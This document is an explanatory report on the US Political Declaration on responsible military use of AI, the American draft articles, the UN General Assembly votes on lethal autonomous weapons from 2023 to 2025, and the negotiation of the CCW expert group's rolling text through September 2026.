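# The US Political Declaration on military AI and the UN votes on autonomous weapons

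## The UN talks and the two American texts of 2023

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a non-binding list of good practices for armed forces that use AI. The United States launched it in February 2023, and close to 60 states had endorsed it by October 2024, according to a Pentagon count reported by DefenseScoop (2024). Also in 2023, the UN General Assembly began to vote on resolutions about autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. UN documents call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The United States voted for the Assembly's 2023 and 2024 resolutions but not for the 2025 one, and in November 2026 it opposed opening treaty negotiations in Geneva.

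*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey from the American Society of International Law, assesses that a clear majority of states in the Geneva talks want a binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that creates legal obligations for the states that join it. The survey places the United States among the opponents. It is therefore an open question whether the declaration complements a binding instrument, by covering matters that a weapons treaty would not, or gives governments something to endorse instead.

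### Geneva and New York

Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose parties meet in Geneva and add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and booby traps. The first meetings were informal. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group), which consists of government delegations.

The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2023) recorded that its task for 2023 was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", which left open whether the measures would be binding. By late that year delegations had not even agreed on a definition of LAWS. The Australian campaign group SafeGround (2025) points out that the expert group missed a 2021 deadline for recommending a policy, and blames a handful of states for abusing the consensus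 rule. SafeGround wants a treaty and so has reason to complain, but the American Society of International Law's survey also attributes the modest results to the consensus requirement. According to *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* (2025), a briefing note by the campaign group Article 36, delegations have worked since 2024 on successive drafts from the chair, known as the "rolling text", but still have no mandate to negotiate a legal instrument.

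A real argument for the rule, though, is that a treaty would leave the arsenals of states that refuse to join it as they are. In the record of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), Russia's delegate defended the expert group by saying that all the key states developing these weapons take part in it. Governments that wanted to ban cluster munitions accepted that their treaty would not bind the states that stayed out, and negotiated it at a conference of their own. At the same 2023 committee meeting, fifteen years or so after the ban, Russia voted against a resolution supporting it, and the United States, India and Israel were among 35 states that abstained.

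In 2019, the CCW parties endorsed eleven guiding principles by consensus. *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a proposal by the United States and five of its allies, reproduces them all in an annex. Under the principles, international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, applies in full to autonomous weapons. Humans stay responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States that acquire a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use, and risk assessment should form part of design and testing. A government can accept these principles whatever it thinks about a treaty. The principle on human-machine interaction, for instance, allows that interaction to take "various forms" at various stages of a weapon's life, so it does not require a human decision at the moment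 of attack.

The last principle is that the CCW "offers an appropriate framework" for the issue, which does not rule out other forums. By November 2023 Russia and the United States were making stronger claims. Russia was citing the principles as confirmation that the expert group was the "only and best forum", and the American delegate was calling the CCW "uniquely appropriate".

The General Assembly in New York is the obvious alternative. Each UN member has one vote there and a majority decides, so no single state can block a text. Draft resolutions on weapons go first to the Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee. Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations. The first one on autonomous weapons, adopted in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions according to The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot*, did not oblige any state to change its weapons. But the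 Assembly can commission reports and convene talks, and it can host treaty negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states to conclude a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by 2026. He wanted it to prohibit those that work without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, and to regulate all others. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach.

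### The declaration's two versions

The State Department published the declaration on 16 February 2023 at a summit on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had organised in The Hague. Fifty-seven governments, including China's, agreed on a general call to action there. The American text was more specific, listing twelve practices, but no other state had publicly endorsed it by late October. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed a revised version with ten measures.

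Negotiation with those states had changed the text in at least three ways. The largest cut was a clause on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Lawfare, it was dropped because many of the signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. Lawfare considered the other changes improvements or very minor.

The November version of the US declaration dropped the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* had quoted from the February version. The wording on runaway systems also softened. The February version said states should design military AI with the ability to detect unintended consequences and to shut down, as the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*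 reported. The November version listed these abilities as examples of "appropriate safeguards" that states might choose.

By the middle of the month 45 states had joined the United States. Those listed in the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) are mostly European states and American allies, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia, but the list also includes Singapore, Morocco, Malawi, Liberia and Libya. China was "notably absent", Wang wrote in the *South China Morning Post*, and Russia, India and Israel are not on the list either.

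Austria's endorsement of the declaration bears on whether the declaration complements a treaty or substitutes for one. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed that the CCW open negotiations on a binding instrument. Austria's endorsement therefore cannot mean that it prefers voluntary practices to a treaty, and the number of endorsers is not a count of states opposed to one.

The State Department hosted the endorsers' first meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024. There were 54 endorsers by then, and the 161 participants came from 60 countries, including some that had not endorsed the declaration. The endorsers planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, according to *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a note by the law firm Akin. This gave the endorsers a place to exchange practice.

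### The measures that bear on weapons

The declaration covers "military AI capabilities". The best guide to that term is the commentary by Steene and Jenks (2023), *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped to develop the declaration. The term includes weapons, but also intelligence analysis, decision aids for commanders, payroll and personnel promotions. The text reproduced in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) does not contain the words "autonomous weapon". It first mentions weapons in the third measure, as "such weapon systems", a phrase that seems to be left over from an earlier draft because no earlier sentence mentions any weapons.

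Five of the ten measures matter most for weapons. Under the measure on law, states should take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of military AI consistent with their "respective obligations". The word "respective" means that a state takes on no obligations here from treaties it has not joined. Under the measure on oversight, senior officials should supervise the development and deployment of high-consequence applications. Steene and Jenks note that this measure does not cover use, which they place under the measures on law, care and training.

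States should test each system rigorously within a well-defined set of uses and throughout its life. If a system keeps learning after deployment, they should also check that its critical safety features have not degraded. States should train the people who use or approve a system to understand its limits well enough to make "context-informed judgments" and to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without thinking. They should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

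These are sensible engineering and management practices, and a military that followed them would probably make fewer mistakes. But the text prohibits no weapon or use of a weapon beyond what the law already forbids.

The declaration also lacks verification. One measure makes data sources and design methods auditable, but only by a state's own defence personnel, and Steene and Jenks write that the drafters did not intend outsiders to have that access. Endorsing states undertake to "release appropriate information" about what they have done, but there is no inspector and no common format for reports. The declaration does not add to or alter endorsing states' legal obligations.

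Observers disagreed early on about how the declaration would affect the prospects of a treaty. An official of Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for one, called the February version an attempt to "radically undermine" the effort. In *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, an article on the website of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the Georgetown University analyst Lauren Kahn suggested that the November version could offer a practical path towards binding agreement. The text gives her view some support, because endorsers promise to promote the measures "without prejudice to ongoing discussions on related subjects in other fora". This clause formally leaves those talks unaffected, but it does not commit anyone to help them succeed.

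### The Pentagon directive behind the declaration

Three weeks before the summit in The Hague, the U.S. Department of Defense had reissued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an internal policy that dates from 2012. Its central rule requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" on the part of commanders and operators.

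This rule governs design and does not require anyone to approve each target. A commander may decide where and for how long a weapon will operate, activate it, and leave it to select targets within those limits. If the weapon cannot finish an engagement within them, it must stop or return to an operator for more input. Human Rights Watch (2023) listed the phrase among the ambiguities in the 2012 edition that the new one failed to clear up. The flexibility has been useful to American diplomats, and CNAS (2023) described the phrase as a centrepiece of the American position at the UN.

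The directive also sets up the senior review that Steene and Jenks give as an example of what the declaration means by oversight. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. A second approval is required before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. Some weapons are exempt from this review, such as operator-supervised defences that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person could respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that operators and commanders must be trained on how the weapon's autonomy performs in realistic conditions, which is close to the declaration's own measure on training.

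The declaration most closely resembles the directive where the directive repeats the five AI ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. It calls, in nearly the same words, for "explicit, well-defined uses", testing across the "entire life cycles" of a system, methods that the department's own personnel can audit, steps to "minimize unintended bias" and the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system. In substance, the United States asked other governments to adopt its own rules, which required little of it. The November text drops the best-known of these rules, the one on human judgment.

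The declaration grew out of a US policy that a president can rewrite without consulting any endorser. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, of 5 June 2026, gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask about safeguards in case a revision curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgment. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) appeared.

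### The draft articles of March 2023

The other American text, a set of draft articles, deals only with autonomous weapons and is part of the Geneva talks. Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom, and the United States submitted it to the expert group in March 2023, and Poland joined them in a revision that May.

The seven articles look at first like a short treaty. Under Article 1, states must not design autonomous weapons to target civilians, to conduct attacks that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm, or to conduct attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. States may develop autonomous weapons only if users can anticipate and control the effects as far as the law requires in the circumstances. Developers can help ensure this by limiting the types of target, the duration of an operation or the area it covers.

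Articles 2 to 5 apply the basic rules of humanitarian law to the people who use the weapon. Under distinction, the duty to attack only military objectives, commanders must intend to strike such objectives and the weapon must be reliable enough for the purpose. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and commanders should weigh factors such as how well the weapon identifies targets and whether civilians are likely to enter the area while it operates. Precautions include warnings, monitoring and changing the time or place of the attack. A commander may also need to consider using an autonomous weapon as a precaution in itself, if it would put civilians at less risk than the alternatives. A combatant may rely on the machine's selection of targets in good faith and with due diligence, and the urgency of the situation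 counts in judging whether that reliance was lawful. Article 6 covers accountability through training, investigations and a responsible human chain of command.

Article 7 says that the draft articles create no legal obligation, and their many "musts" restate duties that states already have. In this respect the proposal differs from the two-tier approach that it otherwise resembles. Guterres wanted to prohibit weapons for functioning without human control or oversight. The draft articles contain no such prohibition, and they would allow a weapon that nobody supervises after activation, provided that its users could anticipate and limit its effects well enough to comply with existing law. The seven articles also omit the Pentagon's phrase on human judgment, though an annex repeats the expert group's earlier conclusion that human judgment is essential for compliance.

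In May 2023 the expert group adopted non-binding conclusions on existing law instead of the draft articles or any of the rival proposals. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* records that the sponsors tried again in 2024 with additional states, including Estonia. In November 2023 the American delegate told the First Committee that states had to clarify the law in this way "before a legally binding instrument could be responsibly negotiated". On that account the draft articles were a step that might lead to a treaty, though the delegate did not say when the preparation would be complete.

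The texts and the possible treaty differ as follows.

| | Scope | Forum | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration (November 2023) | All military AI, from weapons to payroll | Outside the UN, among the states that endorse it | None; a political commitment |
| Draft articles (2023) | Autonomous weapons | CCW expert group in Geneva, by consensus | None of their own; they restate law that already binds states |
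| Assembly resolution | Autonomous weapons, in the resolutions since 2023 | General Assembly in New York, by majority | None; a recommendation |
| Binding instrument | Autonomous weapons; under the two-tier approach, a ban on some and rules for the rest | A CCW protocol, a separate conference or the General Assembly | Binds the states that join |

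## American votes for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024

Austria, which would soon endorse the declaration, submitted the first draft resolution on autonomous weapons to the First Committee on 11 October 2023. Six days earlier, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, had jointly called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). Austria's draft asked for much less. According to UN Press' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), it would have the Assembly stress the urgent need to address the concerns these weapons raise, in particular through the Geneva expert group. The Secretary-General would collect the views of governments, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and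 industry, and report back in 2024. The United States voted for the resolution, which a government could support without wanting a treaty.

The committee approved the draft on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. On 22 December the full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 78/241 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Ten fewer states voted, which explains most of the drop in votes in favour.

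The UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) summarised the definitions, concerns and proposed next steps that governments had sent in. Austria then proposed a second draft resolution, with 27 co-sponsors. Its main addition was a round of talks in New York in 2025, which would include all states for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The committee approved the draft on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The Assembly adopted it on 2 December as resolution 79/62, by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States voted yes again, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no. Neither this resolution nor the 2023 one opened treaty negotiations.

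The argument for taking the subject to New York was partly that more states could take part. In the UN General Assembly's record of the 2023 meeting, Indonesia's delegate welcomed a dialogue that would involve states outside the CCW, and Argentina's wanted the views of governments that do not usually take part in Geneva. Campaigners also objected to how the consensus rule was used in Geneva. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) accused India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting it. If that is right, it is a little odd that the United States voted in both 2023 and 2024 for a resolution that took the subject to New York, though its explanation of vote partly accounts for this.

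### The explanation of November 2023

Before the committee voted, the American delegate said the United States was "pleased to support" the draft, although parts of it could be "further refined". The delegate did not specify which parts. The delegate also said the Secretary-General's report could help the expert group, provided it reflected the views of all UN members and was pragmatic about where consensus was possible.

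The United States also voted yes on all eleven paragraphs that the committee voted on separately, including some that other governments did not support. One paragraph affirmed that international law, including human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. India voted against it, and China, Israel and Russia abstained. Another recognised the Secretary-General's work on the subject in his New Agenda for Peace, the policy brief in which he had set the 2026 deadline for a treaty. Voting for this paragraph did not mean accepting the deadline, but a government could abstain to keep its distance, and Poland, a co-sponsor of the American draft articles, abstained.

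American support did not extend to "a parallel process" or anything else that would weaken the expert group's central role. The delegate's reason was that governments send military, legal and technical specialists to Geneva as well as diplomats. On this view, the Assembly could commission a report as long as it fed into the Geneva talks. This position is coherent, but it leaves every decision subject to the consensus rule.

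The delegate said that "the time is not right" to begin negotiating a treaty, but the United States did not refuse to discuss one. Governments had submitted more than 15 proposals to the expert group in two years, some of them for binding instruments, and the United States had backed mandates that allowed the group to consider them all. But it regarded its own draft articles as "the best vehicle for progress", and wanted states to finish clarifying existing law before negotiating a treaty.

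This sequence is weak because the clarification also needs consensus, so any government that dislikes the draft articles can delay both them and the treaty. Russia, for example, told the same meeting that it opposed any binding instrument. The American delegate did not say what should happen if the preparatory work stalled.

Other sponsors of the draft articles took positions similar to that of the United States. Australia's delegate also said that the time was not yet right, that the draft articles were the best vehicle and that parallel processes would be harmful. Japan called the articles one of the best foundations for further work.

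The US delegate did not mention the declaration, although Vice President Harris announced its first group of endorsers the same day. South Korea's delegate, by contrast, used an explanation of vote to promote the follow-up to the Hague summit on military AI. This was an obvious occasion for Washington to present the declaration to the committee as an alternative to a treaty, if it had wanted to.

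### The American position in 2024 and the consultations of May 2025

In 2024 the United States explained its vote on behalf of a group of states, as Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) records. It gave its own reasoning that year in a 16-page submission to the Secretary-General under resolution 78/241.

The United States again preferred the expert group, which by then had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". It described the group's work as progress towards "the ultimate goal of producing an instrument", which could mean either a treaty or a voluntary code. It also argued that humanitarian law already contains the prohibitions and regulations that autonomous weapons need. It said new bans could harm civilians by slowing the development of more precise weapons and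 leaving armed forces with cruder ones. As examples, it cited the Aegis and Phalanx systems, which navies have used for decades to defend ships.

The concern about missile defences is a better argument against a badly drafted ban than against any ban, because a two-tier treaty could leave them alone. The United States claimed that its own draft articles follow the two-tier approach, but it resisted making human control the test. It pointed out that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike has control of the weapon but exercises little judgment. Automation that takes over basic tasks may leave the operator more time to think. The button example shows why a treaty that required only human approval could achieve very little. It does not show that states should do without a treaty, since a treaty could require judgment instead.

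Unlike the 2023 explanation, the submission also mentioned the declaration. The United States called the declaration "complementary to but independent from" the expert group and said its measures applied to the full range of military AI.

Governments were more divided over one operative paragraph of the second resolution than over the whole text. In committee, the paragraph drew 20 abstentions and 4 votes against, compared with 13 and 3 for the whole text, according to Reaching Critical Will's tally. At least seven states therefore abstained on the paragraph but not on the resolution. The tally gives only totals, so it does not show whether the United States was one of them.

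The New York consultations that resolution 79/62 had called for opened on 12 May 2025. Australia delivered a joint statement there for 21 states, listed in the Permanent Mission of Australia to the UN's *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). They included all six governments that had sponsored the draft articles with the United States in May 2023, but not the United States itself. Its absence is weak evidence of disagreement, since a large country may prefer to speak for itself. However, the United States had spoken for a group in 2024, and its closest partners on the subject joined this statement without it.

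### Why Russia, India, China and Israel did not vote yes

All four governments agreed with the United States in 2023 that the expert group was the right place for these talks. They differed on whether a report to the Assembly would threaten the group. The United States thought the report could help.

Russia objected most strongly. Its delegate said that the resolution was meant to undermine the expert group, and that existing law did not need updating for these weapons. He also thought autonomous weapons could outperform human operators and reduce error, and the United States wrote something similar about precision a year later. But Russia rejected a binding instrument outright, while the United States had said only that it was too early for one. In 2024 Russia voted against the whole text and ten of its paragraphs, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative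 of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024).

India voted no in 2023 because it thought the resolution duplicated existing efforts and went beyond agreed concepts. It abstained in 2024 because, according to *India's Explanation of Vote* (2024) by its Permanent Mission to the UN, the expert group was already dealing with the full range of concerns.

China's abstention in 2023 makes it hard to read these votes as a measure of support for a treaty. Its delegate said that China supports a binding instrument to prohibit fully autonomous weapons "when the conditions are right", after states agree on definitions and other matters. On paper, this is more favorable to a treaty than anything the United States said that day. China abstained partly because of the choice of forum and partly because the text often referred to autonomous weapons without the word "lethal". India and Israel also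 objected to leaving out the word, which Israel feared would broaden the debate and slow progress. The United States did not object, and the title of its own draft articles omits the word too.

Israel also regarded humanitarian law as a sufficient framework for any future use of these weapons. In its 2024 submission, the United States took a similar position but added that states should spell out how the law applies. It also said it no longer thought a working definition unnecessary, and conceded that disagreement about which weapons were under discussion was dividing governments.

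### How the declaration's endorsers voted

No endorser of the declaration voted against resolution 79/62, and more than 30 of the 54 states that had endorsed it by March 2024 voted yes. These include Britain, France and Germany, and all five states that chair the declaration's working groups. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) shows that 15 states abstained and nine UN members cast no vote. Three of the abstaining states, China, India and Israel, are not endorsers, so at most 21 endorsers abstained or did not vote.

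A government can vote yes without wanting a treaty, so the table below also includes what some of the main states have said about whether they want one.

| State | Endorses the declaration | Committee, November 2023 | Assembly, December 2024 | Stated view of a binding instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Yes | Yes | Yes | Proposed negotiations in 2018 |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | "The time is not right" (2023) |
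| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Time not yet right (2023) |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Against "an arbitrary deadline" (2023) |
| China | No | Abstained | Abstained | For a ban on fully autonomous weapons, in the right conditions (2023) |
| India | No | Against | Abstained | Wanted common definitions from the expert group (2023) |
| Israel | No | Abstained | Abstained | Existing law is sufficient (2023) |
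| Russia | No | Against | Against | Opposed to any (2023) |

Austria, which sponsored both resolutions and helps to chair a working group under the declaration, wants both texts. Russia wants neither.

Between the committee vote of 2023 and the Assembly vote of 2024, seven states moved from yes to abstention: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. Apart from Nicaragua and Ukraine, all are on NATO's eastern flank. The most likely explanation is the war in Ukraine, which has made drones central to Ukraine's defence and Russia's neighbours warier of limits on new weapons, but the roll call doesn't record reasons. Poland and Estonia had sponsored the draft articles, so by late 2024 some US partners in Geneva were more reluctant than the United States to support the resolution in New York.

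### Complement or substitute

The United States describes the declaration as complementary, which answers the campaigners' early charge that it would undermine a treaty. The two sides disagree partly about what replacing a treaty would mean. A voluntary text might take a treaty's place in law, governments might cite it as a reason not to negotiate, or it might take up the time and attention that negotiations need.

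The declaration does not legally replace a treaty on autonomous weapons, since states that endorse it remain free to negotiate and join one. It also has a wider scope than such a treaty, so the two would overlap only in part. In 2024 the General Assembly addressed the subjects in separate resolutions, one on AI in the military domain and one on autonomous weapons. UN Press reported that year that Egypt's delegate supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons and international norms for other military uses of AI.

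Egypt wanted more than a difference in scope. In 2023 its delegate asked that any guidelines on military AI state explicitly that they are "without prejudice" to efforts to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. The declaration's "without prejudice" clause protects ongoing talks but does not mention that they might aim for a prohibition. Egypt also wanted the work to take place under the UN, and the declaration does not meet that demand.

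The charge that the declaration serves as an argument against a treaty is harder to settle. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the CCW has considered political declarations on autonomous weapons as well as proposals to ban or regulate them, so governments in Geneva already knew that a declaration was one of the competing options. In 2023, Türkiye's delegate proposed giving priority to a voluntary code of conduct and confidence-building measures, and warned that a binding text without an agreed definition would be open to abuse. A government with that view could point to the American declaration as the sensible next step.

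The United States did not argue this way in either document. It based its case against early negotiations on the expert group, existing law and the draft articles. It came closest in the 2024 submission, which lists the declaration beside the Pentagon's directive and ethical principles as evidence that the United States takes the problem seriously. Such evidence can make a treaty seem less urgent even if nobody says so. The draft articles are a much more plausible substitute, because they deal with the same weapons in the same forum and the United States wanted that work done first.

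Contrary to the campaigners' charge, Lauren Kahn suggested that the declaration could lead towards binding agreement, because states that get used to common practices may later accept common rules. The objection is that this could take too long. Brazil's delegate, who had just described two years of chairing the expert group, told the committee that some governments wanted a direct route to a treaty because they expected innovation to outpace diplomacy, while others hoped to develop the weapons and preferred to understand their possibilities before accepting restrictions. A long period of voluntary practice suits the second group whether or not it ends in a treaty.

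The declaration takes diplomatic effort because it has its own meetings and working groups, and a foreign ministry with two or three arms control specialists cannot send them to everything. The United States used a version of this argument against others. In its 2024 submission, it warned that efforts outside the expert group which leave out interested states or do not work by consensus "may lead to fragmentation and divergent approaches". The declaration is outside the expert group, and China, Russia, India and Israel have not endorsed it. The United States would presumably answer that the declaration is about military AI in general and so does not compete with the group. That is a fair answer for uses such as payroll software, but less so for the measures on testing, training and deactivation, which also apply to autonomous weapons.

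Like opponents of the resolutions, South Africa worried about duplication. It voted for the 2023 text but abstained on the request for a report, citing the cost and the work already under way in Geneva. However, nobody in that debate complained that the declaration was taking up their time, and Austria helped run a working group while gathering 27 co-sponsors for its second resolution. Smaller ministries may struggle to do both, but their votes in New York would not show this because voting takes little work.

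## The Geneva rolling text and the American position, 2024 to September 2026

Two weeks after the First Committee's vote of November 2023, the CCW parties gave the expert group a new mandate. The group was to formulate elements of "an instrument" by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", and to consider "other possible measures". It was also to take account of the CCW's existing protocols. The chair read the mandate out when he opened the group's last session, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

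Those protocols are binding, so governments that wanted a treaty could treat the work as the drafting of another one, while those that did not could treat the same paragraphs as material for guidelines or a code of conduct. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN quoted the words about the instrument's nature in explaining India's vote in New York in November 2025. Türkiye joined the consensus on the last day of the Geneva talks but put on record that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one, according to the United Nations transcript. Austria called the same text a basis for negotiating a protocol. The talks could hardly have continued if the mandate had settled the question, because Russia could block a mandate that promised a treaty and Austria could block one that ruled it out.

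### From the first draft to the December 2025 text

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, compiled the rolling text in the summer of 2024 from states' earlier proposals. Article 36 (2024) found useful elements in the 26 July version but expected delegations to weaken it. By November, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the text covered what counts as an autonomous weapon, how humanitarian law applies, and human control and judgement. The chair revised it several times in 2025.

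The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has five parts, which cover the working definition, the application of humanitarian law, prohibitions and limits on use (including human judgment and control), legal review and testing, and accountability. The introduction describes the wording as provisionally agreed, on the understanding that no part is final until the whole text is.

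In July 2026 the chair turned the text into a draft final report. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two sets of further suggestions from him in August and a revised draft on 3 September. UNODA also lists working papers that year from Egypt and Türkiye but none from the United States, which argued its position in the meetings and through its embassies.

### The definition, the prohibitions and legal review

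The December text describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counts as autonomous even if a person has set the target parameters in advance, or if it only damages objects.

At the last session, delegations argued over how much human planning would exclude a weapon from the definition. The chair proposed excluding systems if the people responsible for an attack had determined both the specific target, or group of targets, and the moment of engagement. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Norway's delegate gave the examples of a vehicle with a known licence plate and a particular convoy on a particular road. A drone sent to find any enemy tanks in an area would still be covered by the definition.

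The United States proposed "timing of attack" in place of "moment of engagement". Britain preferred "circumstances of engagement", Japan backed the American wording and Canada could accept either. China wanted to make the condition optional or delete it. Its delegate pointed out that armies have used passively activated weapons since the First World War and that operators cannot know in advance when these weapons will go off. Requiring a known moment would therefore bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition.

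The resulting definition was fairly broad. On the last day, the chair recorded that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or primary function, and that it still covers a weapon if a person chooses only a category of targets and the system picks among them. A week later the American delegate praised the definition as "flexible and clear", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The United States had once thought a definition unnecessary, so here it moved towards the other governments and helped with the drafting.

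Governments disagreed about whether the text should add to humanitarian law, though nobody disputed that the law applies in full. The December version prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law. It also prohibits using them against civilians, or when their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The American draft articles of 2023 had contained much the same prohibitions, so the United States had little reason to oppose these.

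The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed two further restrictions in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the second would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC argued for the second rule on the grounds that other objects can change status quickly. For example, a civilian bus that has carried soldiers may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC noted that earlier versions of the rolling text contained this second rule but the July 2026 draft did not. The American view that existing law is sufficient counts against both proposals, although the ICRC did not say who had asked for the deletion.

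On 3 September the chair deleted another provision. In the December text, it said that states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. The mandate had postponed the question of legal force, and by the last week delegations had no verb they could all accept. The chair left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil both regretted his decision.

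The provisions on legal review also shrank. The December text called for reviews of new weapons, and for further reviews when a modification significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. France later named reviews of modified systems among the elements missing from the final report. The American delegate said the group needed more time on the same topic. These reviews can matter a great deal for weapons that run on software, since an update may change what a weapon attacks without changing anything a soldier can see.

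On accountability, the December text said that responsibility cannot pass to machines. It called for a responsible chain of command, training, understandable interfaces and internal mechanisms to investigate incidents. The American draft articles had also included investigations. On 3 September the chair reworded two of the later paragraphs to reflect "varying national obligations" and to avoid interference in states' internal matters. France afterwards said that the practical side of accountability needed more work. Türkiye stated for the record that the word "must" bound it only to its existing obligations, since it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules on attacks. The United States has not ratified that treaty either. The declaration's reference to "respective obligations" also allows for differences between states' obligations, so the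 Geneva text moved closer to the declaration on this point.

### Human judgment and control

According to the December text, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons lawful. At the March 2026 session, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many delegations objected that this wording would not protect civilians.

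The American phrase describes how a person behaves. A commander can act carefully and in good faith but have no way to limit or stop a weapon after launch, and the word "control" is meant to rule that out. The United States objected to the word in 2024 on the grounds that control may be meaningless, giving the example of someone who presses a button by reflex. The December text addresses this objection by including judgment as well as control.

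Varella, who coordinates the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, links the American refusal to a domestic dispute. Weeks earlier, the Pentagon had pressed the AI company Anthropic to change terms of use that prohibited fully autonomous weapons, and the government had designated the company a "supply chain risk" when it declined. The dispute may have hardened the American position, but it cannot have started it, because the United States was already resisting the use of human control as a test in 2024, before the change of administration in January 2025.

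The American attitude to a treaty seems to have changed. In 2023 Washington said only that the time for negotiations was not right. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, cites a senior diplomat who said in September that the American position had hardened over the previous six months and that Washington now favoured something closer to guidelines than to a treaty. The diplomat is unnamed and is the only source for this account, which implies that the hardening began in about March 2026, more than a year after the new administration took office.

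At the last session, delegations settled on the phrase "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier word order but accepted this one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Italy's delegate later described the control as direct or indirect. The new order looks like a concession to the United States because it removes the phrase "human control". The United States also compromised, and its delegate afterwards praised the group for explaining "the necessity for control and human judgment".

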